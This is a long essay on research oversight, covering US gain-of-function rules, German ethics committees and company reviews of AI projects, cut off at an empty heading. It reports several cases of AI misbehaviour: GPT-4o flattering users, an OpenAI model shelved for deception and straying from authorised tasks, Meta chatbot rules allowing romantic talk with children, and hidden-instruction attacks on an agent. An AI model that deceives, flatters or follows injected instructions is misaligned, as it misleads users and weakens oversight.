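The United States set the pattern with policies issued in 2012 and 2014. They listed 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the plague bacterium, and seven effects an experiment might have, such as making an agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment. Under the 2014 policy, a scientist who worked with a listed agent had to tell the university, even if the experiment seemed harmless. A local committee of at least five people then decided whether the work could have a listed effect and whether somebody could directly misuse the results. If so, the university had 30 days to tell the funding agency and 90 days to send it a plan for reducing the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment, tightening security or publishing less. The agency had to approve the plan.

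The list of agents took part of the decision away from the scientist who wanted the project to go ahead. A scientist may sincerely believe that an experiment is safe, but can hardly be mistaken about whether it uses a listed agent such as Ebola virus. However, dangerous work on unlisted agents, including all coronaviruses, escaped review.

### Two bird-flu papers

Neither policy existed in 2011, when two teams finished studying whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison both found that it could. NIH had funded the research and thought the question mattered for preparing for a pandemic. Its officials knew what the scientists were trying to find out, but the funding process had no formal step for asking what to do with the answer.

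The concern surfaced when the teams tried to publish. Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the teams sent their papers to Science and Nature. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts, to review them. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The New York Times ran an editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday". In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

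By then every remedy had serious drawbacks. The viruses existed, and the conference audience had heard the main result. The US government had no system for giving the missing details only to the health officials who needed them. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the revised paper to an American journal. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June. In the same week as the board's second vote, the US government issued its 2012 policy, which ordered agencies to look for similar projects among those they were already funding.

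### A panel with little to review

In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services to review proposed experiments likely to produce enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Funding agencies such as NIH decided which proposals to send to the panel and, after receiving its advice, made the final decision.

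According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Public counts from the early 2020s put the number reviewed at three or four. The number may be low only because few scientists propose such work, so the critics' case depends on the projects that the panel never saw.

NSABB (2023) found the definition that triggered review too narrow, because it overemphasized pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A proposal to make a deadly virus somewhat more contagious could fall outside it. The most heated dispute is over coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. The panel never reviewed that research. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible, and Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, testified that the work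 did not meet the definition of gain-of-function research, meaning research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Critics dispute this. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an internal NIH committee judged which proposals counted.

Nobody has proved whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or naturally, but the dispute shows a flaw in the process either way. The officials who decided whether to refer a project worked for the agency that wanted to fund it, and they depended on what grantees told them. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not reported one result as promptly as its grant required.

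### What is in force now

A revised policy in 2024 lengthened the list of agents and combined the local and federal reviews in one system. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had already prepared procedures for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and would suspend some work already under way. The order allowed 120 days for writing the new policy, which took more than fourteen months.

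The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. It covers any biological agent, if the research risks one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition, which would probably have ruled out both bird-flu studies. Research that only might meet it goes to review:

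| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Lead scientist | States in writing whether the project might meet the definition |
| Before applying | Local committee | Helps the scientist weigh risks and benefits |
| Application | Official at the institution | Certifies that the application is accurate |
| Before funding | Funding agency | Looks for risky projects that the scientist did not declare |
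| Before funding | Single independent body for the whole government | Makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days |
| During the project | Lead scientist | Stops and reports within 24 hours if the work may meet the definition |

The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. This improves on the earlier system, in which an undeclared project could easily stay undeclared. Even so, a random audit would have at most a one-in-four chance of including any given wrong "no". Institutions and scientists that break the rules can lose their federal funding and face a ban of up to five years, and scientists can be punished for failing to recognize dangerous work as well as for hiding it. These penalties strongly encourage universities to look hard for such work and scientists to avoid the field.

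*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects that agencies have paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

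Much of the system is not yet running. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to universities, but in *Immediate*, a list of rule changes, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers that month to watch for it. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged stay paused until the guidance is ready. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. American scientists currently face a ban and a pause without the review meant to separate acceptable projects from forbidden ones.

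### Germany's committees

Germany left the job to its universities and research institutes. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, urged these institutions to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research. The committees can consider research on any subject if somebody could misuse the results to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. They could discuss the gait-recognition software that a police force wanted, since it threatens the protesters' freedom.

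By September 2024, at least 122 such committees or similar bodies were advising more than 300 institutions (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*). In surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the committees reported 124 cases and advised against nine outright. The 124 cases average about 15 a year nationwide, or about one per committee every eight years.

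The true number is higher, because many institutions did not answer. In the latest survey, covering 2022 and 2023, the institutions that replied had 59 committees, 11 of which had heard at least 30 cases between them. If committees at the other institutions were equally busy, the national total for those two years would be about 62 cases, or one per committee every four years. A committee that hears cases so rarely can hardly build up experience.

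Nobody counts AI cases separately. Of the 30 cases, seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, and the other 15 had no stated subject. Some of these may have involved AI, but the answers often gave too little detail to tell, probably because of confidentiality.

The cases also differed from the bird-flu type. Committees rejected two projects outright in those years, both because of military connections. One was an energy project that a committee considered an arms collaboration, and the other had Chinese partners known to work with China's military. A list of dangerous experiments would have missed both, although either could have caused an outcry at a university that had pledged to do only peaceful research.

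Some committees did what the system had failed to do in 2011. One required researchers working with potential pandemic pathogens to report any risky results back to it before publishing them. For an engineering project with an obvious military use, a committee recommended escalating the matter to the institution's board and the responsible federal ministry.

The committees only advise, and researchers usually decide whether to consult them. The institutions' contact persons estimated their committee's visibility at less than 50% on average, and a quarter of them put it below 30%. The DFG's application rules help a little, because applicants who see a direct risk of serious misuse must explain how they will reduce it. Those who see no such risk don't have to write anything, and nobody is known to audit applicants' answers.

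### An invitation from Switzerland

Neither the German committees nor the American rules would have helped Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. The company had used AI for years to look for new medicines and rule out toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited it to a conference on the misuse of new technology. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues tested whether their software could find poisons instead. Within hours it proposed thousands of highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, and in March 2022 they published a warning in Nature Machine Intelligence.

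"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) describes how researchers realized that their drug-discovery software could also be used to design toxic molecules. "The thought had never previously struck us", they wrote. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these did not apply to people who worked on computers. The American rules of the time reflected the same assumption, since they covered laboratory work with listed agents.

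Ekins ran the company, so the concern did not have to pass through layers of management. But nobody had the concern until very late, and then only because of an invitation that might never have arrived. Stanford's applicants recognized the same danger in their own toxicity software because they had to answer a question about misuse on a grant form before they began. These cases are good evidence that scientists can often see the problem themselves if somebody makes them look for it.

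### Microsoft and the DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a dangerous toxin. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Bruce Wittmann and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, began to investigate whether AI software for designing proteins could help somebody get past these checks. Working only on computers, they found that some companies' screening software missed many of the AI-altered designs.

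Before telling the public, the researchers informed government officials and took the problem to DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists, who spent several months writing and testing improvements. Most of the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work as intended. The paper came out in Science in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds these and decides which researchers may see them. The government had no such arrangement in 2012, when NSABB wanted to keep back parts of the bird-flu papers.

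The team borrowed its approach from computer security, where people who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker and wait for a fix before announcing it. This works best when a few identifiable defenders can make the fix. It also requires someone to recognize the flaw, and here a chief scientific officer was involved from the start. A junior researcher with the same idea might not have found a dozen outside experts willing to help.

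The remaining 3% and the suppliers who don't screen are a matter for governments. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter urging US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). From July 2027, recipients of NIH money will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

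### Could AI have committees like these?

The American policy mostly does not cover AI. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous biological agent designed on a computer. Designing the agent, or writing the software that designs it, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. So the review begins when the design reaches the laboratory, which may be too late if the software is already free to download. A White House group will monitor the field.

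In 2023 Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed extending the life-science rules to large language models and redefining the categories of worrying research to suit them. A local committee could then ask a research team what its model might enable before the team trained or released it.

The main objection is that general-purpose models have no short list of dangerous experiments. A virologist's proposal names the virus and the change the experiment might produce. A team that trains a language model on billions of pages does roughly the same thing whether the result helps pupils with homework or criminals with fraud, and the team may not know what the model can do until after testing it. Life-science committees also ask whether somebody could misuse the results directly. A paper on a cheaper way to train models makes every use of AI slightly easier, including harmful ones, and a committee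 that stopped research for that reason would have to stop most of the field.

Some people have suggested simpler triggers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Computing is easy to measure, but the software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was far too small to reach either threshold. In Science in 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues proposed that governments test advanced biological models before release, especially those trained on very large amounts of data or on particularly sensitive data. Sensitive data seems a more promising trigger, because researchers usually know whether a dataset describes dangerous pathogens.

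The objection is also weaker now that the American rules for biology are based on outcomes instead of a list of agents. An AI committee could likewise ask whether a project would help somebody evade DNA screening, break into computer systems or identify people in a crowd. The tuberculosis researchers' experience suggests that such broad definitions can include work that few people would consider dangerous. A narrow list of specialized tools would cause fewer such mistakes, but it would not cover the general-purpose models that most people use.

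Those models mostly come from companies. The 2026 policy strongly encourages institutions without federal research money to adopt similar oversight, but requiring it would take further rules or legislation. Germany's committees, too, mainly serve universities and public research institutes. A company's own review therefore largely determines whether anyone examines its models or products before outsiders object to them.

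## Company review of sensitive AI projects

A sensitive-use review is a company's internal examination of AI projects that match a list of warning signs. Company reviewers have some advantages over a university committee, since they can question the engineers, see a contract before anybody signs it, and appeal to executives who can cancel any project. But the company decides what its reviewers may look at, and it often loses money when they reject a project. Microsoft and Google have published more about their reviews than most companies have.

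### Microsoft's three triggers

Microsoft began reviewing sensitive uses in 2018 and gave the job to a new Office of Responsible AI the following year. Employees must report any AI system they help to develop or deploy if somebody could foreseeably use or misuse it in one of three ways. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists them with examples:

- It could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, like software that sets priorities for access to health care.
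- It could cause serious physical or psychological injury, like a safety alarm in a factory.
- It could restrict people's human rights, like cameras in public places that might interfere with the right to assemble.

Because the triggers include misuse, a team can't avoid review by having good intentions.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) explains what happens after a project is reported. The Sensitive Uses team, whose members include lawyers, engineers and social scientists, questions the project's developers and reads their documents. It takes new or especially serious cases to a panel of experts from across the company. Then it sets requirements that the project must meet before going ahead, on top of the rules for all of Microsoft's AI systems. Microsoft has turned down some work after these reviews.

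Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one case through an earlier version of the process. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and confirming who prisoners were as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three. After the local reviewer gathered the facts, a working group of experts decided on each use separately. It rejected the use at traffic stops because the software makes more mistakes outdoors and with women and minorities, and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed a trial inside the prisons if the agency trained its staff and kept people in control. The agency then dropped its plan for traffic stops.

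This is probably the California police request that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has publicly said the company turned down. Splitting the request in three let Microsoft refuse the most objectionable part without losing the customer. But the group called scanning drivers' faces at traffic stops "premature", which suggests that better software could make it acceptable. People who think the police should never do this would disagree. The reviewers partly addressed that objection by also concluding that society needed to debate the technology and pass laws about it first.

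The same process produced the controls on Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft's voice-cloning service. Customers must apply and state their purpose, the speaker must consent, and technical checks help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. These rules would have stopped the health institute's laboratory from cloning a dead spouse's voice from old voicemail messages. The three general triggers might not have, since the pill reminders improved people's health and nobody on the project expected them to injure anyone. The case would be harder if the spouse had recorded the voice and agreed to the plan before dying.

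### What 1,900 cases can show

Microsoft's reviewers handled about 600 cases between July 2019 and May 2023, and more than 1,900 in total by June 2026. The pace rose from about 14 a month in the year before May 2023 to about 38 a month in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved AI agents or similar automation, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Separately, Microsoft checked nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. For these, employees answer a few factual questions, which leave less room for wishful thinking than asking a salesperson whether a deal might infringe human rights. Software then assigns the requirements that apply.

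Most of the published examples are ordinary products. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, went to review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers worried about accuracy, harmful content and outsiders tricking it with hidden instructions. The resulting safeguards include asking for approval before it sends or changes something, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. A radiologist must now approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. These changes seem useful, but neither product was likely to cause a scandal.

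Microsoft doesn't appear to publish how many projects it has refused, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewing 1,900 cases prevented dozens of scandals or mostly improved products nobody would have objected to. The company would risk little by publishing an annual count of refusals without naming customers.

The process depends on employees to report their own projects, and some of those employees stand to gain from a sale. It also covers only AI systems, while much of what a cloud company sells is general-purpose. In September 2025, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had cut off services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after a newspaper reported mass surveillance of Palestinians. The company has since promised to strengthen its reviews of national security contracts before signing them, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen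 human rights governance* (2026).

Escalation is the best-designed part of Microsoft's system. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a council of senior executives that meets quarterly to oversee the program, and the program's leaders regularly brief a committee of the board. Under the older version of the process, senior leaders decided new, high-impact cases themselves. It is unclear how many individual projects now reach them, because policy and statistics can easily fill a quarterly meeting.

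### Google's use of precedent

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video. The principles listed technologies Google would not build, such as weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. A small central team, later called Responsible Innovation, reviewed projects against the principles.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes four steps. At intake, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas, so they did not rely only on teams coming forward. During analysis, they weighed benefits and harms, consulted specialists, and compared the case with earlier decisions. They then decided whether Google should pursue the application, and finally recommended tests and changes. Decisions that might affect several products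 went to a council of senior executives.

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* shows how one precedent developed. Google had worried since 2017 that software for judging borrowers might be unfair. In 2019 a committee at Google Cloud rejected a credit-scoring product because, with the data then available, it could disadvantage women and minorities. The committee confirmed its decision in 2020. Meanwhile, a second committee, made up of four senior executives who all had to agree, was considering requests from individual customers. After it had declined many of these requests, Google Cloud paused all custom work on creditworthiness. The pause saved reviewers from repeating the same argument, and salespeople knew not to promise something the company would refuse.

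Precedent could also lead reviewers to loosen a restriction. In 2018 Google's executive council supported a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition and advised the cloud team to work on narrower tools. Google later spent several years developing a service that recognizes only celebrities, and the council approved it.

Past rulings help least when a project doesn't resemble any earlier one. In 2021 Google's council considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It let research continue cautiously but ruled that the company should not launch any such model without a full review.

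OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put Google under great commercial pressure to bring out its own chatbot, Bard, quickly. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who headed the reviewers' team, took the recommendation out of their report and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment, and that the edits had corrected mistakes and added further risks to the report.

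Either way, the executives did not learn from the report that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. The review took place, as the 2021 ruling required, but its most important result got no further than the head of the review team. A company could, with almost no effort, require that any reviewer's recommendation to stop reach the deciding executives unedited, with any disagreement from the head attached.

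### Moving the team and dropping the weapons ban

WinBuzzer reports that Google had completed its first 100 reviews by the end of 2018 and found that most projects fit its AI principles. In 2022 Google moved the central review team into its company-wide compliance office to centralize oversight, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. It did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

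In January 2024 Gennai left the post, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that 90% of the team was moving to Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's products. That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the separate responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, which builds the company's main models. He wanted these teams closer to the people building the models and said the changes would make responsibility clearer.

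Reviewers who work beside engineers learn about projects sooner, but they may also come to depend on colleagues whose launches they would have to oppose, as the ethics advisers did at the genome project. Pichai also said Google was investing more in testing inside Trust and Safety. Testing can show that a product insults people or gives dangerous advice, but somebody other than the testers has to ask whether Google should build it.

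In February 2025 Google removed the list of technologies it would not build. It cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In the new principles, reproduced in Principles.design's *Google AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and rigorous testing. A reviewer who could once reject a weapons project by pointing to a rule now has to argue that the project lacks appropriate oversight, and a manager who wants the contract can dispute that.

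Google still describes a layered system of oversight in its latest annual report, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*. Outsiders can't easily tell how it compares with the system that carried out 500 reviews in 2023.

### The drone-swarm contest

Google was still reviewing military work in 2026. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that turns commanders' spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Its entry was among the successful ones, but on February 11, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was dropping out, citing a lack of "resourcing".

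Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (April 28, 2026) reported that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records its reporters had seen. Google confirmed a contract for classified military work the same day.

If those records had not leaked, the withdrawal would have looked like a staffing decision, and anyone judging Google's reviews from its public statements would have missed what may be their most important success of the year. Staffing is a much easier reason to give than ethics, because a company that tells the Pentagon its project is unethical may lose other contracts, and one that tells the public will have to explain why it accepted similar work.

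Companies can also get undeserved credit if they leave a contest because they expect to lose, then let people believe they left for ethical reasons. Bloomberg's wording establishes that the withdrawal came after the review, but the official reason may also have been partly true. Only the review's written conclusion, with a date, could settle how much the review influenced the decision.

The review also came late. Google had already submitted an entry when it withdrew, so either nobody had examined the project at the proposal stage or somebody had let it through. Because the contest's purpose was clear from the start, a review before submission would have spared Google an awkward withdrawal. Still, the case meets the standard for early detection, because people who could stop the project heard the concern more than two months before outsiders did. The case also shows that a review can lead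 a company to abandon work its written rules no longer forbid.

### Chatbot rules that everybody approved

Meta also had reviewers. In August 2025, Reuters obtained the company's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, the rules let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

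According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta deleted the passages about romantic talk with children only after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

"Erroneous" could mean that nobody noticed the passages, which is plausible in such a long document. A lawyer might check only the legal sections, and each department might assume that another had read the examples. But the rules also prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Sorting responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones may have helped make that line seem reasonable, because a bad example can look tolerable beside a worse one. The document noted that acceptable responses were not necessarily ideal.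 Reviewers may have been asking which responses the company had to block, when they should also have asked which ones it could defend in public.

Meta had also been warned. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers and that staff in several departments had raised concerns. The passages were still in place about four months later, when Reuters sent its questions. Senior leaders could hardly have been surprised by the subject in August, though nobody has shown that they had read the document.

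Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had written and approved the document and who chose its examples. The answers would show whether the people who approved the document had actually read it, but Meta does not appear to have answered publicly.

Microsoft has since written a policy for chatbots that hold long personal conversations. It requires teams to keep the chatbots from acting too much like people and sets limits to prevent users from becoming emotionally entangled, with extra protection for young people. Reviewers could cite such a policy to reject Meta's passage without first winning an argument about it.

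### Google's censored search engine

The people running Dragonfly, a Google project to build a censored search engine for China, reportedly kept reviewers away from it. Google had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010, after years of complying with government censorship. In 2017 a small group began developing a new version that would hide results about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018, when only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it. The Intercept later reported that a prototype linked each user's searches to a phone number, which would have made it easier for the authorities to identify people who looked up forbidden subjects.

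Google normally reviewed new products for privacy. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who worked on Dragonfly's privacy review, told The Intercept in November 2018 that the head of Google's China business did not think the privacy, security and legal teams should be able to question the project. The Intercept also reported that the project's managers left privacy and security staff out of important meetings. Google had described the work as exploratory and said it had not decided to launch anything.

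Google's leaders knew about the project and Pichai supported it, so better reporting by the privacy team would not have stopped it. The reviewers could still have made the leaders confront the danger that Google might help the police find a dissident. People can object to censorship and accept Pichai's argument that a compromise would give Chinese users a better search engine. That argument is much harder to make for a search engine that also records who searched for what.

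Secrecy caused the problem with Google's Dragonfly project. The managers had an understandable reason for it, since a leak could have ruined their talks with the Chinese government. But reviewers especially need to see projects that a company wants to hide from its own staff. The few people cleared to know about a secret project could include one privacy reviewer who reports directly to the chief executive. Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly.

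### OpenAI's board and ChatGPT

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, with a duty to the public and the power to dismiss the chief executive, as many critics of company review want. Helen Toner, a former board member, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about ChatGPT and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection but gave no details. Altman and two other OpenAI executives sat on the board and must have known, so Toner's complaint concerns the outside members.

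OpenAI staff need not have been hiding anything. They considered ChatGPT a modest research preview, and developers could already use similar models, so a rule requiring executives to tell the board about major technical advances might not have covered it. But the release suddenly let millions of people talk to the model free of charge, which changed who used the technology and for what. Rules for informing a board should cover that kind of change too.

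OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to approve the release of powerful models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, on some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done this without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied it and then confirmed it. Nothing in Microsoft's systems prevented a product team from starting a test without asking the board.

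### The last check before release

Companies that build the most advanced models now test them for dangerous abilities and behavior before release. For example, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes testing whether a model could significantly help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks, and whether it can do expert work on its own. Microsoft can release low- and medium-risk models with suitable safeguards, but high-risk models need further review and protection. It promises to pause development and release if it can't reduce a risk enough.

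Such checks sometimes stop a valuable product. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

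This is better evidence than the drone-swarm withdrawal, because a named official gave the reason. Companies probably find it easier to admit a failed safety test than an ethical objection to a customer's project. Admitting the failed test makes OpenAI look careful, and the company had no contract to turn down.

Some of the behavior OpenAI tested for, such as deceiving users, would also anger the public, since dishonesty counted heavily in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues. But alignment tests mostly check whether a model does what its developers want. If a Meta chatbot had flirted with a child, it would have passed a test based on Meta's rules, because those rules allowed it. The table compares what people objected to in several cases with what a test before release could find.

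| Case | Main objection | Would a test before release find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules | Romantic talk with children | Only if the testers used stricter rules than Meta's |
| Google's search engine for China | Censorship, and records of who searched for what | No, because the software worked as planned |
| Drone swarms | Using AI to direct weapons | No, because directing drones was the purpose |
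| The University of Zurich's Reddit bots | Researchers secretly deceived people | Probably not, because the researchers told the model to invent a persona |

Even a fault in the model itself can get past the tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. After the update, the model flattered users, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged people's anger. OpenAI admitted the following month that some of its expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. But the measured results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it. Many users complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to delay releases over problems with a model's personality, even without clear measurements.

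Companies could cheaply supplement all these tests by surveying outsiders, much as Eriksson and colleagues did. If Meta had shown a few hundred ordinary adults 20 of the most questionable examples from its chatbot rules, it would almost certainly have learned what people thought of romantic talk with children. Companies worry that outsiders will leak their plans, but a survey can describe a practice without naming the company or product. Somebody would still have to choose the right examples, and people who have come to see a practice as normal may not think to include it.

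## Staff who raise objections

Companies can also learn what people will object to by listening to their own staff. An engineer on Google's censored search engine wanted reviewers to question it, and some of OpenAI's testers disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release. People working on a project know what the data contains, what the customer says in meetings and which features somebody added last week. Reviewers mostly work from a description, usually written by someone who wants the project approved.

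Staff miss things too, because they are probably more comfortable with AI than outsiders are, and anyone who finds a project repugnant has probably avoided joining it. A good warning may therefore come from a new hire or an engineer on a neighboring team. But those people usually can't reach senior leaders except through a manager.

### Why bad news stops on the way up

Most people dislike delivering bad news, even when it isn't their fault. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, 1970) describes a psychology experiment in which volunteers learned that a caller had either good or bad news for another participant. Volunteers with good news were much more likely to pass on the whole message, while many of the others mentioned the call but not what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable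 messages".

Their volunteers were dealing with strangers and had little to lose. In a later experiment by Bond and Anderson (1987), students had to tell another person that person's test result. The students hesitated over a bad result only when the other person could see them, which suggests that they minded being seen as the messenger more than causing distress. If so, hiding the messenger's identity should help.

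Staff may have to raise objections with the same person who decides their promotions. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively. The sample was small, but some staff at AI laboratories probably have the same fear.

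Warnings can also fail to reach decision-makers when nobody is afraid to speak up. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at one of NASA's centers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The officials who approved the launch the next day did not know about the objection.

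The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who kept quiet were following the rules. NASA let each level settle the problems within its authority, and the seal problem looked settled because engineers had seen damage on earlier flights and repeatedly judged it acceptable. Each level also gave the next a shorter summary, so the top officials saw one accepted risk among many. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides up work and information keeps people from knowing things, even if nobody hides them.

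The head of the laboratory in the pill-reminder example could easily conclude, as NASA's managers did, that a worry already talked over with the engineer did not need to be reported. A rule that managers must escalate unresolved concerns would not help, because this one would count as resolved. The rule that would have helped with Bard, sending the deciding executives every recommendation to stop, would work better here if it also covered recommendations that were later withdrawn.

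### Concerns without power

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports the ethical concerns of engineers on five continents, drawn from 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The concerns included military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineers' industry should exist. Many engineers could describe a problem clearly but could not get it fixed, because the company had no incentive to fix it or because they could not afford to lose their jobs. Training them to spot ethical problems would have done little to help, since they had already found the problem. People who answer a survey about ethics are probably more worried than most, and not all of these engineers worked on AI.

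For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Interviewees complained that frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. An employee who has learned whom to tell about a problem may find that the person has moved to another job.

More recent evidence comes mostly from public disputes, several of them at Google. TIME reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. They were continuing an argument that began with Project Maven.

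### Project Maven

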